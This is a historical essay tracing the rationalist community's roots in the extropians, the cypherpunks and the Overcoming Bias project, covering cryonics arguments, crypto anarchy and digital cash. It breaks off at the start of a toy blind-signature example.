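# Origins of the Rationalist Community: Extropians, Cypherpunks and the Effort to Remove Cognitive Bias

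## The three groups, today's rationalists, and what descent can mean

The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and from 2013 also around Slate Star Codex, which continues as Astral Codex Ten. The name is unrelated to Descartes's rationalism. Members use probability theory and psychology to try to reason better, and many of them fear that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe. The community played a large part in starting the field of AI safety, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Writers on its history often trace it to two groups of the 1990s, the extropians and the cypherpunks, and to a project of the 2000s to remove systematic errors from human judgement.

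The community has no membership roll, and members disagree about where it ends. Its best-known organisations are in and around Berkeley, California. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies AI safety, the Center for Applied Rationality teaches reasoning techniques, and Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and a conference campus. The community also has its own winter festival. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile essay, describes nearly five hundred people at the Berkeley celebration in December 2025, with a choir, readings and a speech from the stage about not surviving AI.

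Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, overlaps with the rationalist community but is distinct from it. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents (about 22%) called themselves effective altruists. The share of surveyed effective altruists who had first heard of their movement through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 to about 8% in 2020. The two groups are easily confused in the current debate because politicians have mostly attacked effective altruism, while journalists have looked for the rationalists behind it.

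That argument began on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Attention soon moved from the warning to the people giving it. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpreted the campaign as a way to discredit concern about AI before it could lead to legislation. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, the editor Josh Marshall noted that Coxon had spent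 formative years among rationalists in London. Marshall found much of the movement's thinking absurd, but added that its absurdity would not make AI safe. The same caution applies to the history of the movement, since the origin of a belief can explain who holds it but is weak evidence of whether it is true.

### The groups and their dates

The extropians were transhumanists, people who believe that technology could and should overcome biological limits such as ageing. They were mostly libertarian and gathered from 1988 around the magazine *Extropy*, the Extropy Institute and its mailing list. The institute's president, More (1997), wrote in *Extropy Institute information* that it wanted technology to bring longer life, greater intelligence, space settlement and better "rational thinking", among other things.

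The cypherpunks were activists who, from 1992, wrote and promoted cryptographic software to protect privacy and limit the power of the state. In *Cypherpunks List (fwd)*, their co-founder May (1992) described a mailing list of about a hundred people working on projects such as digital cash and anonymous remailers, which forward email without revealing the sender.

Overcoming Bias was a group blog about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. Its main writers were the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the first content of LessWrong, a site where readers could also publish.

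The dates below for the two older groups come mainly from messages by their own members. Most of the later dates, up to 2017, come from Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Max More and Tom Bell publish the first issue of *Extropy*. Tim May writes the "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" and hands it out at a cryptography conference. |
| 1991 | The extropians' mailing list opens. |
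| September 1992 | The cypherpunks hold their founding meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area; their mailing list starts at about the same time. |
| November 1996 | Yudkowsky writes the first version of the essay "Staring into the Singularity". |
| February 2000 | The first message goes out on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), Yudkowsky's offshoot of the extropians' list. |
| July 2000 | The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, today's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, incorporates. |
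| November 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias. |
| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky hold a long debate there about how suddenly AI might surpass people. |
| January 2009 | Someone writing as Satoshi Nakamoto launches Bitcoin. |
| February 2009 | LessWrong opens. |
| February 2010 | Yudkowsky begins *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial that brings LessWrong many of its readers. |
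| May 2012 | The Center for Applied Rationality makes its name public, some ten months after its founders filed the papers. |
| February 2013 | The psychiatrist Scott Alexander starts Slate Star Codex. |
| September 2017 | A new team opens a rebuilt LessWrong to the public after a slump. |
| 2022 | Supporters of the fastest possible AI development take the name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc). FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, goes bankrupt. |
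| September 2026 | Coxon resigns, and US officials attack effective altruism by name. |

Several of these dates differ between sources. LessWrong's history page puts SL4 at "around 2001", as does Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, but Rice's date comes from the list's archive, which begins on 6 February 2000. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, remembered the cypherpunks' list as starting in October 1992, although Eric Hughes, its first administrator, was already calling it "recently formed" on 25 September. More (2000) himself once mistyped the year of the magazine's first issue, and another subscriber corrected the error. These errors are small, but much of this history rests on what participants later recalled, and a dated message is more reliable where one survives.

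SL4 and the Singularity Institute came six years before Overcoming Bias, so Yudkowsky was working on superhuman AI well before the campaign against bias began. According to LessWrong's history page, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how people on SL4 reasoned, tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence), and left to do AI safety research alone. When that went too slowly, Yudkowsky began teaching the reasoning skills that the research would need. On this account, teaching rationality was a way to recruit people for AI safety. But the account covers only Yudkowsky's motives, and Hanson, who started Overcoming Bias, may not have shared them.

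### What makes a group an ancestor

Claims of descent in this field tend to be loose. Kleske writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind "trace their intellectual DNA" to the rationalist subculture. DNA passes from parent to child in one way, but beliefs, friends, customs and grants pass between groups in different ways, so showing that one was passed on doesn't show that the others were.

Under a stricter definition, an intellectual ancestor of a group is an earlier group that passed people, ideas, habits or money to it. Documents must be able to establish the route, and the later group must have turned out noticeably different because of what it received. This excludes groups that merely came earlier, as every mailing list of the 1990s did before LessWrong, and groups whose contact with the later one made no difference. Ancestry can also be partial, since a movement may get its founders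 from one predecessor and its doctrines from another.

People are the easiest to trace. In November 1992 May reported that Hughes and Hal Finney had built a working remailer for the cypherpunks. Fourteen years later, one of the earliest surviving snapshots of Overcoming Bias listed Finney among its 21 contributors. This firmly links the two groups, but it doesn't show which ideas Finney brought with him, since people change their minds. People also leave groups. Perry Metzger started the extropians' list, according to a later message about its history, but both he and May had left it by early 1994. In 1996 May guessed that "perhaps a dozen or so" of the cypherpunks list's several hundred readers were still on the extropians' list. He was no longer on that list himself, but his guess suggests that the overlap was small by then.

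An idea has passed from one group to a later one when the later group's members got it from the earlier group, rather than thinking of it themselves or finding it in a book anybody could buy. The best evidence is an explicit acknowledgement, followed by a peculiar term or mistake with only one known source. Similar opinions are weak evidence, and careless dating makes them even less reliable. In 1997, for example, More posted a description of *Extropy* that promised readers articles on encryption and electronic money. It could be mistaken for an early form of the cypherpunk programme, but the cypherpunks had first met almost five years earlier.

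Habits are hard to trace because hardly anyone writes down where they came from. Those that may have been passed down include arguing everything out on open mailing lists, betting on one's beliefs, and signing up for cryonics, the preservation of a person at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. In 1993 the extropians tried to reduce the noise on their list with ratings for posters and posts, which May considered worse than the noise. LessWrong opened in 2009 with votes on posts and comments, but its programmers had adapted the code of Reddit, a discussion site that already used votes, so the similarity does not show that the practice came from the extropians. Showing that a habit was passed down requires finding people who practised it in both places and ruling out a more ordinary source.

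Money passes from one group to the next when a donor to the first, or someone who made a fortune through it, funds the second. Tax filings and grant records can show much of this, though there may be little to find for the extropians' early years. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, one of the Extropy Institute's two founders recalled that they were graduate students with no money, "before Silicon Valley gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". If so, the institute had members and ideas to pass on but no endowment. The phrase "grew out of" is as vague as "DNA", and a founder has an obvious interest in claiming distinguished successors.

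The division splits Kleske's sentence into several smaller claims that each need separate proof. Forlini reports that many effective altruists went to work at the three companies Kleske names. This is evidence that people from a neighbouring movement joined the companies, but it does not show that rationalists funded them or that their leaders took their plans from LessWrong.

### Common cause: the example of Vernor Vinge

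Two groups can also resemble each other because both drew on the same outside source, even if neither influenced the other. Even a striking resemblance is evidence of influence only if it would have been less likely had the groups never met.

The clearest case is Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In his novella "True Names" (1981), people meet inside a computer network under invented identities, and anyone who learns a rival's legal name has that rival at their mercy. Vinge also popularised the singularity, a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. The *Transhuman Page*, a web guide to transhumanism, credits him with the concept and describes him as a favourite author of many transhumanists.

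The influence of Vinge's "True Names" on the cypherpunks is unusually well documented. In 1988, May's *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* anticipated people doing business "without ever knowing the True Name, or legal identity, of the other". In 1992 May told the extropians that "True Names" described the cypherpunks better than the punk outlaws of William Gibson's novels did. After a long conversation with Vinge, May (1994) wrote that the story had been important in forming the idea of crypto anarchy, May's forecast that encryption and anonymous payment would put much of life beyond the reach of governments. May had first read the story in 1986, in a circulating photocopy. May (1995) described its "explicit role" in the group's early motivation and named the cryptographer David Chaum and the novelists Orson Scott Card, Neal Stephenson and John Brunner as other sources.

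The extropians read Vinge as well. More's *Extropian Principles reading list* recommends "True Names" and "The Ungoverned", a story set in a society without a state. Of the four novelists May credited, the list includes Vinge and Stephenson but not Card or Brunner. It also includes Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, published in 1995, so it dates from that year or later and is poor evidence of what extropians were reading in 1988.

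Vinge's themes appear in both groups, but this does not show that either group passed them to the other. May, at least, could not have got them from the extropians, because the photocopy of 1986 came two years before the first issue of *Extropy*. Some extropians may have learned of Vinge from cypherpunks, but the shared reading gives no reason to believe it, since transhumanists read heavily in Vinge's genre and would very probably have found the books without help. Vinge belonged to neither group but was curious about the extropians, and by 1994 had been forwarded some of the cypherpunks' messages by an acquaintance.

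The two groups were nonetheless in contact. May wrote the November 1992 message for the extropians' list because several people there had asked about the cypherpunks, and he said in it that several extropians were already active in the group. One of them, Yanek Martinson, was working on a hardware encryption device. This is good evidence that the groups shared members, and it does not depend on Vinge's influence. Showing that ideas also passed between them would require a message in which a member of one group credits the other, or an idea too unusual for both groups to have taken from the same books.

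Shared politics also needs care as evidence of descent. More's list also includes Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, and in his account of the magazine he asks how "spontaneous order", the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for order that arises from many free choices without a planner, could help people handle rapid change. May thought it natural that some cypherpunks were libertarians, though in the same message he counted socialists and Marxists among them. Rand and Hayek had large readerships long before 1988, so people on the extropian and cypherpunk mailing lists could have come to distrust government independently.

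## The extropians: life extension, optimism and markets

At Oxford in the mid-1980s, Max More concentrated on economics from a libertarian perspective and became strongly interested in life extension, according to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000). The Observer (1995) reported that he was also the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics company. In 1987 he moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California, where he met Tom W. Bell, another graduate student. The two published *Extropy* in the autumn of 1988, printing 50 copies.

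Bell wrote as Tom Morrow, and Max O'Connor became Max More as "a constant reminder to keep moving forward". Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* dates O'Connor's change to his arrival in California. Reboil's *Extropy*, a list of the magazine's contents, suggests a later date, since his byline in the fifth issue was still O'Connor.

### What More took from FM-2030, Drexler and Hayek

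Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, a writer and teacher at USC, already advocated changing human beings as well as their circumstances. He had renamed himself FM-2030 after the year he would turn 100, by which time he expected medicine to have conquered death. He also predicted abundant solar and atomic energy, robot workers, working from home and colonies on Mars. He became the third founding member of the Extropy Institute and so influenced the extropians directly.

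In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He treated ageing as a physical disorder like any other, with brittle bones and failing memory caused by damaged molecules and misplaced atoms. If that is right, a machine small enough to enter a cell and put the atoms back could make an old body young. Drexler thus presented immortality as an engineering problem, though the machines still had to be designed and built.

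More drew on Hayek for his view of how progress happens. Hayek's case against central planning starts from the fact that knowledge is scattered. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbourhood buys and an engineer knows which part keeps breaking, and no central office can gather all of this in time. Market prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. When tin runs short, its price rises, and buyers everywhere use less without needing to know why. More applied this reasoning to research. He argued that nobody can know in advance which technologies will work, so many people should be free to try, and that governments slow everyone down when they tax, regulate and close borders. The argument is strongest where a failed experiment hurts only those who chose to run it.

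Other extropians had come to Hayek independently. During the 1980s Drexler and Mark Miller, the main architect of the hypertext project Xanadu, published designs for a network in which computers would auction their spare processing time to busier machines. Prices would rise with demand, giving owners a reason to install more hardware, and the network would need no central scheduler. The two had read Hayek on the advice of their friend Phil Salin, who built the American Information Exchange, an online market for anything from a mechanic's advice to a few lines of code. In 1990 the journal *Market Process* called the three the "high-tech Hayekians", and *Reason* reports that they proudly accepted the nickname.

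### The magazine, the institute and the conferences

*Extropy* ran for 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. Early issues had articles on nanotechnology, neural networks, love and monogamy, and an essay by More called "What's Wrong With Death?". Later ones covered uploading minds into computers, wormholes, ocean colonies, digital cash and Robin Hanson's idea futures, an early name for prediction markets. Goertzel writes that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. *Reason* mistakenly lists the physicist Richard Feynman among the early subscribers; he died in February 1988, months before the first issue. *Reason* may have confused him with his son Carl, who wrote a humorous piece for issue 13.

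The founding date of the Extropy Institute is uncertain. *Reason* gives 1990, but More announced the launch in issue 9 of *Extropy*. The essays in issue 7 date from 1991, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, and issue 10 came out in early 1993. The institute was therefore more likely founded in 1991 or 1992, unless it existed well before the announcement.

The institute held five conferences called Extro, which *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010) describes as the first explicitly transhumanist ones. The first took place on 30 April and 1 May 1994 at the Sheraton hotel in Sunnyvale, California. In *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94*, Whitaker (1994) invited the extropians' and cypherpunks' mailing lists to a party the night before, and welcomed cypherpunks who were not planning to attend the conference.

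In California, extropians socialised in person and had a shared house called Nextropia, costumes, a logo of five outward-spiralling arrows and a special handshake, in which they interlocked their fingers and shot their hands upwards until their arms were straight. But *The Politics of Transhumanism* notes that most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another one and knew the movement only through the mailing list. In the 2001 thread *extropians "handshake*, one subscriber asked how the handshake went, and Graps (2001), who had seen More perform it, could not remember the details.

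### Extropy and the principles

More revised the definition of extropy several times. In 1995 he called it a "measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) redefined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Physicists can calculate entropy, but nobody proposed a unit for extropy or a way to weigh vitality against information. By 2000 the extropians were calling it a metaphor on their website.

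The first statement of principles appeared in issue 6 of the magazine. The table compares version 2.6, from 1995, with version 3.0, from 1998.

| Principle in 1995 | What More asked for | Principle in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | More intelligence and wisdom, an unlimited lifespan, expansion into space | Perpetual Progress |
| Self-Transformation | Moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement, including changes to the body and brain | Self-Transformation |
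| Dynamic Optimism | Positive expectations that lead to action, without blind faith or pessimism | Practical Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Science and technology as the way past the limits of biology, culture and environment | Intelligent Technology |
| Spontaneous Order | Decentralised, voluntary cooperation, above all through free markets | Open Society and Self-Direction |
| None (the text came under Self-Transformation) | Reason, criticism and readiness to admit error | Rational Thinking |

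The main change was political. In 1995 More held that the free market embodied spontaneous order, and that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards power shared among autonomous agents. In 1998 he favoured the rule of law and declined to treat any particular economic structure as an ultimate end. He replaced "market-mediated" environmentalism with "non-coercive" environmentalism, and no longer accused some environmentalists of hallucinating catastrophe. He had earlier rejected "central control" by experts, but now rejected only "coercive central control", which left room for hierarchies that people join voluntarily. The new Open Society principle took its name from the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a society that tolerates criticism and corrects itself piece by piece.

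The members' views seem to have changed less than the text. Two years after the revision, Goertzel still described the vast majority as radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He also reported More's frequent claim that air is polluted because nobody owns it. Goertzel based this on people he knew and what he had read, not on a survey.

Goertzel also found a contradiction in the movement's attitude to ordinary people. In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote for the magazine, about the social effects of robots. Moravec replied that people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". More, by contrast, wrote that the ideal extropian would be benevolent out of sheer health and self-confidence. Goertzel considered this contradiction both the core weakness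 of extropianism and a main source of its energy.

### Other kinds of transhumanism

More called extropianism only one "brand" of transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the term transhumanism in the 1950s for humanity's effort to surpass itself by realising more of its nature. Huxley's transhumans would remain human, whereas More regarded humanity as a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence and wanted technology to take people beyond it. Extropianism also rejected the world government that many earlier futurists had hoped for.

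In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association as a home for transhumanists of all political views. It had no counterpart to the extropian principle of spontaneous order, and a social democrat could join without having to reconcile their politics with the magazine's essays on privately produced law. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) also gave the movement a much longer past, beginning with ceremonial burial and describing the desire for new capacities as old as the species itself. The two organisations were on good terms, at least at first. In 1998 More thanked "Nicholas Bostrom" for comments on drafts of the revised principles.

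### The case for cryonics

Life extension was the extropians' central hope, and cryonics was the fallback for those who would die too early to benefit. Max More remained involved in cryonics and later became president of Alcor, according to a biographical note in a collection he edited with Vita-More. The argument for cryonics depends on several premises, and revival is possible only if all of them are true.

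The case for cryonics starts from the claim that a person survives as long as the brain structures that store memory and personality remain readable in principle. *Reading the Unreadable* describes an analogy by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who compared the living brain to a message and the damaged brain to the same message in code. Codebreakers can often recover an obscured text because language is redundant and most wrong solutions are nonsense. If healthy brains are regular in a similar way, a computer might be able to reconstruct the original from the damaged brain. The information is lost only if different originals would have left the same remains. One weakness of the analogy is that nothing guarantees that an injury is reversible, as a code is designed to be. Another is that a perfect reconstruction might be a copy of the dead person rather than the person.

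Cryonics also assumes that the law declares people dead before this information is lost. Alcor's Cryonics magazine (1998) argued from the history of medicine, in which doctors have learned to save people their predecessors considered beyond hope. A legal declaration of death reflects what doctors can do at the time. But brains without oxygen deteriorate quickly, so the procedure described in Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* begins at once. Attendants cool the body, inject a blood thinner and compress the chest to keep the blood moving. Alcor's team then connects a heart bypass machine and replaces the blood with a clear solution. A patient who dies alone, or far from the team, gets much less of this treatment.

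Cooling must then preserve more of the brain than it destroys. Ice crystals rupture cell membranes and tear synapses, the connections between neurons, so cryonicists now rely on vitrification, in which protective chemicals let tissue harden like glass without forming ice. Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep* reports that researchers in Erlangen, Germany, vitrified mouse brain tissue and found that its neurons still functioned after thawing. According to the Lifespan Research Institute, nobody had shown such recovery in brain tissue before. This is progress, but a piece of tissue is much easier to treat evenly than a whole human brain, and the mice had not died of old age in a hospital, as many cryonics patients do. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes work on rabbit brains in which the protective chemicals dried and shrank the brains so severely that researchers could identify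 synapses but could hardly tell whether the full pattern of connections had survived.

Someone must also keep the patients cold for decades or centuries. Many pay with life insurance, and Alcor plans to cover refrigeration indefinitely from the interest on that money. An unattended tank boils dry in about 90 days, according to Alcor figures that a commenter quoted on Overcoming Bias, so the patients would stay cold through a power cut but not through a long social collapse. Future engineers must then repair the brain, perhaps with Drexler's molecular machines, or run a working model of it on a computer, and neither technology exists yet for human brains.

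Finally, somebody in the future must want to revive the people who were preserved. One critic on the blog argued that a society able to run minds on computers could create new lives more cheaply than it could restore old ones. The critic also thought that, even if preservation always worked, money spent on global health or on preventing human extinction would buy more years of life. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that if revival became cheap there would be many reasons to revive people. This reply addresses the doubt about motive but not the comparison with other uses of the money. Hanson's wife Peggy had a different objection. She regards his quest as an act of "cosmic selfishness", according to Kerry Howley's magazine article about the couple, which Econlib quotes.

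### Putting numbers on the chain

The extropians usually defended cryonics by arguing that even a slim chance of revival is better than none. But a slim chance may not be worth the price. In "Break Cryonics Down", a March 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tried to settle whether it was by splitting success into ten conditions and multiplying their probabilities.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that all the earlier conditions have been met. *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, a similar exercise, gives the example of social collapse and the bankruptcy of the cryonics company. The two are far from independent, because a collapse would also bankrupt the company. The estimate for bankruptcy must therefore cover only cases in which society survives and the company fails anyway.

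Hanson also put a dollar value on being revived. Someone who earns $50,000 a year, values a year of life at twice that income, and discounts future years at 2% would value a very long second life at $100,000 ÷ 0.02, or $5 million. Hanson halved this because people may only half identify with the revived being. A 5% chance of the remaining $2.5 million is worth $125,000, about the price of the most expensive cryonics plan at the time. Hanson discounted only the years after revival. Discounting for an 80-year wait before revival at the same 2% would reduce the value to about $26,000.

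One reader accepted the ten conditions but gave them much lower probabilities: 99%, 80%, 95%, 0.1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The 0.1% seems to be for the claim that brain science will have workable models of the relevant types of brain cell. One of the 5% figures is for the claim that ordinary freezing preserves the details those models need. The reader put the product at around one in a billion, but it is about one in 7.4 million. The table shows how changing some of the values affects the result, using Hanson's figure of $2.5 million for a successful revival.

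| Change to the reader's values | Chance of revival | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 7.4 million | $0.34 |
| 90% becomes 100% | 1 in 6.6 million | $0.38 |
| One 5% becomes 50% | 1 in 740,000 | $3.39 |
| 0.1% becomes 50% | 1 in 15,000 | $169 |
| 0.1% and both 5% values become 50% | 1 in 148 | $17,000 |

A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. If one condition has a 0.1% chance of being met, cryonics is worth at most $2,500, even if the other nine are certain. The dispute is therefore mostly about one or two scientific questions, and whether the company has a 90% or a 95% chance of lasting hardly matters. Other readers arrived at 0.02% and 0.013%, which shows how little the method constrains the answer when nobody has data for the crucial conditions.

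Breaking the question into parts can itself distort the result. A reader pointed to research in which people who estimated an event as a whole did better than those who estimated its components. Someone, again apparently Hanson, replied that the finding was striking but that the experiment had not tested a chain of conditional probabilities. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show whether such chains help.

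### The forecasts of 1995

The extropians also predicted when their hopes would be realised. Issue 15 of *Extropy*, which The Monetary Future's *Introduction to Digital Cash* (2009) dates to the second or third quarter of 1995, carried a feature called "Future Forecasts". The seven forecasters were More, Drexler, FM-2030, Miller, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonicist Stephen Bridge and the computer scientist Nick Szabo. They estimated, among other things, when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. As of December 2026, neither has happened. FM-2030's own date for the conquest of death is less than four years away, and no medical treatment stops ageing.

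More's 1998 list is a broader test, although he promised only "enormous changes" over the coming years and decades. Worldwide data networks, neural networks, artificial intelligence and software agents have all arrived and changed ordinary life. Nobody has moved permanently off the planet or built Drexler's molecular machines. The extropians predicted computing better than biology and heavy engineering. A subscriber of the late 1990s, writing in Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, used to find the era's timelines "unrealistically optimistic" and now expects much faster progress because of AI. That may prove right, but a forecast for 2010 would still be wrong if the breakthrough came in the 2030s.

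### What More meant by "rational"

For More, being rational meant thinking for oneself. He wanted extropians to accept no final authority, give little weight to claims nobody could check, and admit mistakes readily. He criticized religion, political dogma and comfortable habits of thought.

The philosophy behind this was pancritical rationalism, the subject of a paper he gave at the first Extro conference. The philosopher William Warren Bartley developed it in response to an old problem. A rationalist who demands a justification for every belief cannot justify that demand without arguing in a circle. Bartley gave up the demand and argued that a rational person holds every belief open to criticism, including the belief in criticism.

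To correct a cognitive bias, researchers first have to find an error that many people make in the same direction, which requires a task with a known right answer or some other standard. They can then estimate the error's size and test whether a change in procedure reduces it. The research that the reader cited against Hanson's chain was of this kind, since it compared two ways of asking for an estimate and found that one worked better. Independence of mind doesn't protect against an error that nearly everyone makes, and it can do harm if the best correction is to trust an average of other people's guesses over one's own.

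In 1998 More wrote that science could progressively overcome the mind's "cognitive and sensory biases", but he named no particular bias and proposed no way to measure one. His reading list for that version included Bartley, two books debunking pseudoscience and Stephen Covey's *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*. It had nothing by Daniel Kahneman or Amos Tversky, the psychologists whose experiments in the 1970s founded the study of cognitive biases. In 1995 he had recommended fuzzy logic and General Semantics, Alfred Korzybski's system for distinguishing words from the things they describe, as guides to effective thinking. The extropians therefore wanted to train their minds, but not with the experimental findings that Overcoming Bias would later discuss.

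The two ideas of rationality conflicted most directly over optimism. Max More asked extropians to hold positive expectations because they lead to action, and he insisted that this was compatible with realism. A person trying to remove bias would first ask whether the expectations were accurate, and would treat a habit of expecting good outcomes too soon as an error to correct.

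## The cypherpunks: cryptography against the state, and digital money

The cypherpunks began with software that already worked, whereas most of what the extropians hoped for did not exist yet. Discussions with Tim May led Eric Hughes to host a gathering in September 1992. PGP 2.0, a free program for encrypting email, happened to come out that week, and everyone present got a copy. The guests spent the morning on the basics and the afternoon playing a game with remailers, digital money and information for sale. John Gilmore, a founder of the software company Cygnus Support, offered a computer for the mailing list and offices for monthly meetings.

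Jude Milhon, an editor at the magazine *Mondo 2000*, coined the name "cypherpunks" as a pun on "cipher" and "cyberpunk", the science fiction genre about hackers. May told the extropians that the founders had considered "The Cryptography Research Society", partly because a research group might look harmless to government agencies. By 1994 the mailing list had 500 to 700 subscribers and carried 30 to 60 messages a day.

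### Crypto anarchy

At the founding meeting, May read out his 1988 "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto", which he had written in an hour. Its opening words, "A specter is haunting the modern world", deliberately imitate the *Communist Manifesto*, as May explained in *Cyphernomicon*, the very long FAQ about the group that he released in 1994.

To tax or forbid a transaction, officials must find out that it happened and who took part. Encryption hides what two people write to each other, remailers hide that they are in contact, and digital cash would let them pay without leaving a bank record. People who never learn each other's legal names cannot sue over a broken contract, so May expected them to rely on reputations, which would matter more than credit ratings. He compared the likely effect of these tools on governments and corporations to the effect of printing on the medieval guilds.

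May accepted that criminals would use the same tools. He predicted a trade in national secrets and stolen material, and "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". In 1996 Jim Bell worked out a detailed plan for an assassination market. In the *Cyphernomicon* May also wrote that "the clueless 95%" would suffer under crypto anarchy and that this was just. Others in the group disagreed. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, said that the 95% had never been his target. Phil Karn wanted privacy from everyone, above all from the government, but did not want to overthrow it.

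In November 1993 May explained to the extropians how the change might come about. Consultants and writers would hide income by selling their work over encrypted networks. Their neighbours would hear of it and become less willing to pay their own taxes, until support for the whole system collapsed. May conceded that a supermarket clerk would go on paying. He called the change a "crypto phase change" and preferred this to "singularity", the term popular among nanotechnology enthusiasts, because he thought that nothing really becomes infinite. He also thought it more likely to succeed than the floating colonies that some extropians were discussing, because an ordinary person might one day hide money in a data haven but would hardly volunteer to "man the oars on a floating barge".

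All this depended on governments being unable to stop it. May argued that to ban strong encryption, a government would have to inspect every packet of data, break the confidentiality of lawyers and priests, and find a way to tell encrypted files from compressed ones, which look much the same. He did not believe the United States would go that far. But a government that cannot read a message may still be able to find the person who sent it. Daniel Ray warned the list in early 1993 that anyone who ends up in a face-to-face confrontation with the state loses immediately, because the state has over 10,000 times the force.

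Vinge's "True Names" is about this danger. The hacker Mr Slippery and an ally seize enough computing power to defeat an enemy called the Mailman, who turns out to be a runaway artificial intelligence built by the National Security Agency. They then give up the power, although the government knows their names and may well kill them. Hughes made the story the theme of a cypherpunk meeting in February 1994. The group took from it the importance of concealing one's name. Its main aims were unregulated encryption, anonymous communication, anonymous payment and platforms for leaks, and none concerned AI.

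In 1988 May expected ten years of faster computers to make his revolution "essentially unstoppable". Strong encryption did become common, and people now use it without noticing whenever they visit a bank's website. His forecast was much less accurate about the state. Governments still collect income tax, largely because employers and banks report what they pay.

### Writing code instead of lobbying

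In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) made a more moderate case than May, who looked forward to the collapse of governments. Hughes wrote about what an open society needs. He defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world" and distinguished it from secrecy, which means keeping something from everybody. He added that privacy could become widespread only as "part of a social contract", with people adopting the new systems together for the common good (passage reproduced by Elon University).

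The manifesto's most famous sentence is "Cypherpunks write code". Privacy lobbyists ask legislators to forbid certain uses of information, but such a law needs a majority, applies in one country, and can be repealed by a later majority. A programmer needs nobody's permission to release an encryption program. The program protects people once they install it, and when copies exist in many countries, no legislature can recall them. In the extract kept by Elon University, Hughes writes that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down".

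Not all cypherpunks could program. Sandy Sandfort took "write code" to mean acting effectively on one's own, which might include searching through somebody's rubbish. When some members wanted a more respectable name in 1993, May replied that other organisations could already "present lawyer-like faces to the press" and that the cypherpunks were more useful as the radical side.

An encryption program is useful only if the user's correspondents also have it, and a currency only if people accept it. Finney reported in December 1993 that Karl Barrus had tried to start a simple, non-anonymous cash system for the group, but "there was nothing to spend it on". Barrus ran a remailer that accepted the cash, but other remailers were free.

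The cypherpunks also used ordinary politics when it suited them. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but given the authorities a way to obtain the key. May wanted to fight it with ridicule, lawsuits and denunciations from industry, as well as competing products. The policy failed, but its opponents used so many methods at once that it is hard to tell how much the software contributed.

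### Chaum's blind signature

Digital cash was the hardest part of the programme. Anyone can copy a file, so an electronic banknote needs a serial number that the bank can check against a list of notes already spent. But if the bank records which customer withdrew each number, it can see where every customer shops. The cryptographer David Chaum solved this problem years before the cypherpunks existed. He headed a research group in Amsterdam and founded DigiCash. Chaum was not a cypherpunk, though Hughes had worked for him.

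Chaum described the solution in *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, published in *Scientific American* in August 1992. The customer disguises the serial number before the bank signs it and removes the disguise afterwards, leaving a valid signature on a number the bank has never seen. A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature system, shows how this is possible. The bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All arithmetic is modulo 33, meaning that only the remainder after division by 33 is kept. The bank signs a number by raising it to the 7th power. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it. This raises the original number to the 21st power, since 3 × 7 = 21, and modulo 33 the 21st power of any number is the number itself.

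1. Alice chooses the note number 4 and a secret blinding factor, 5.
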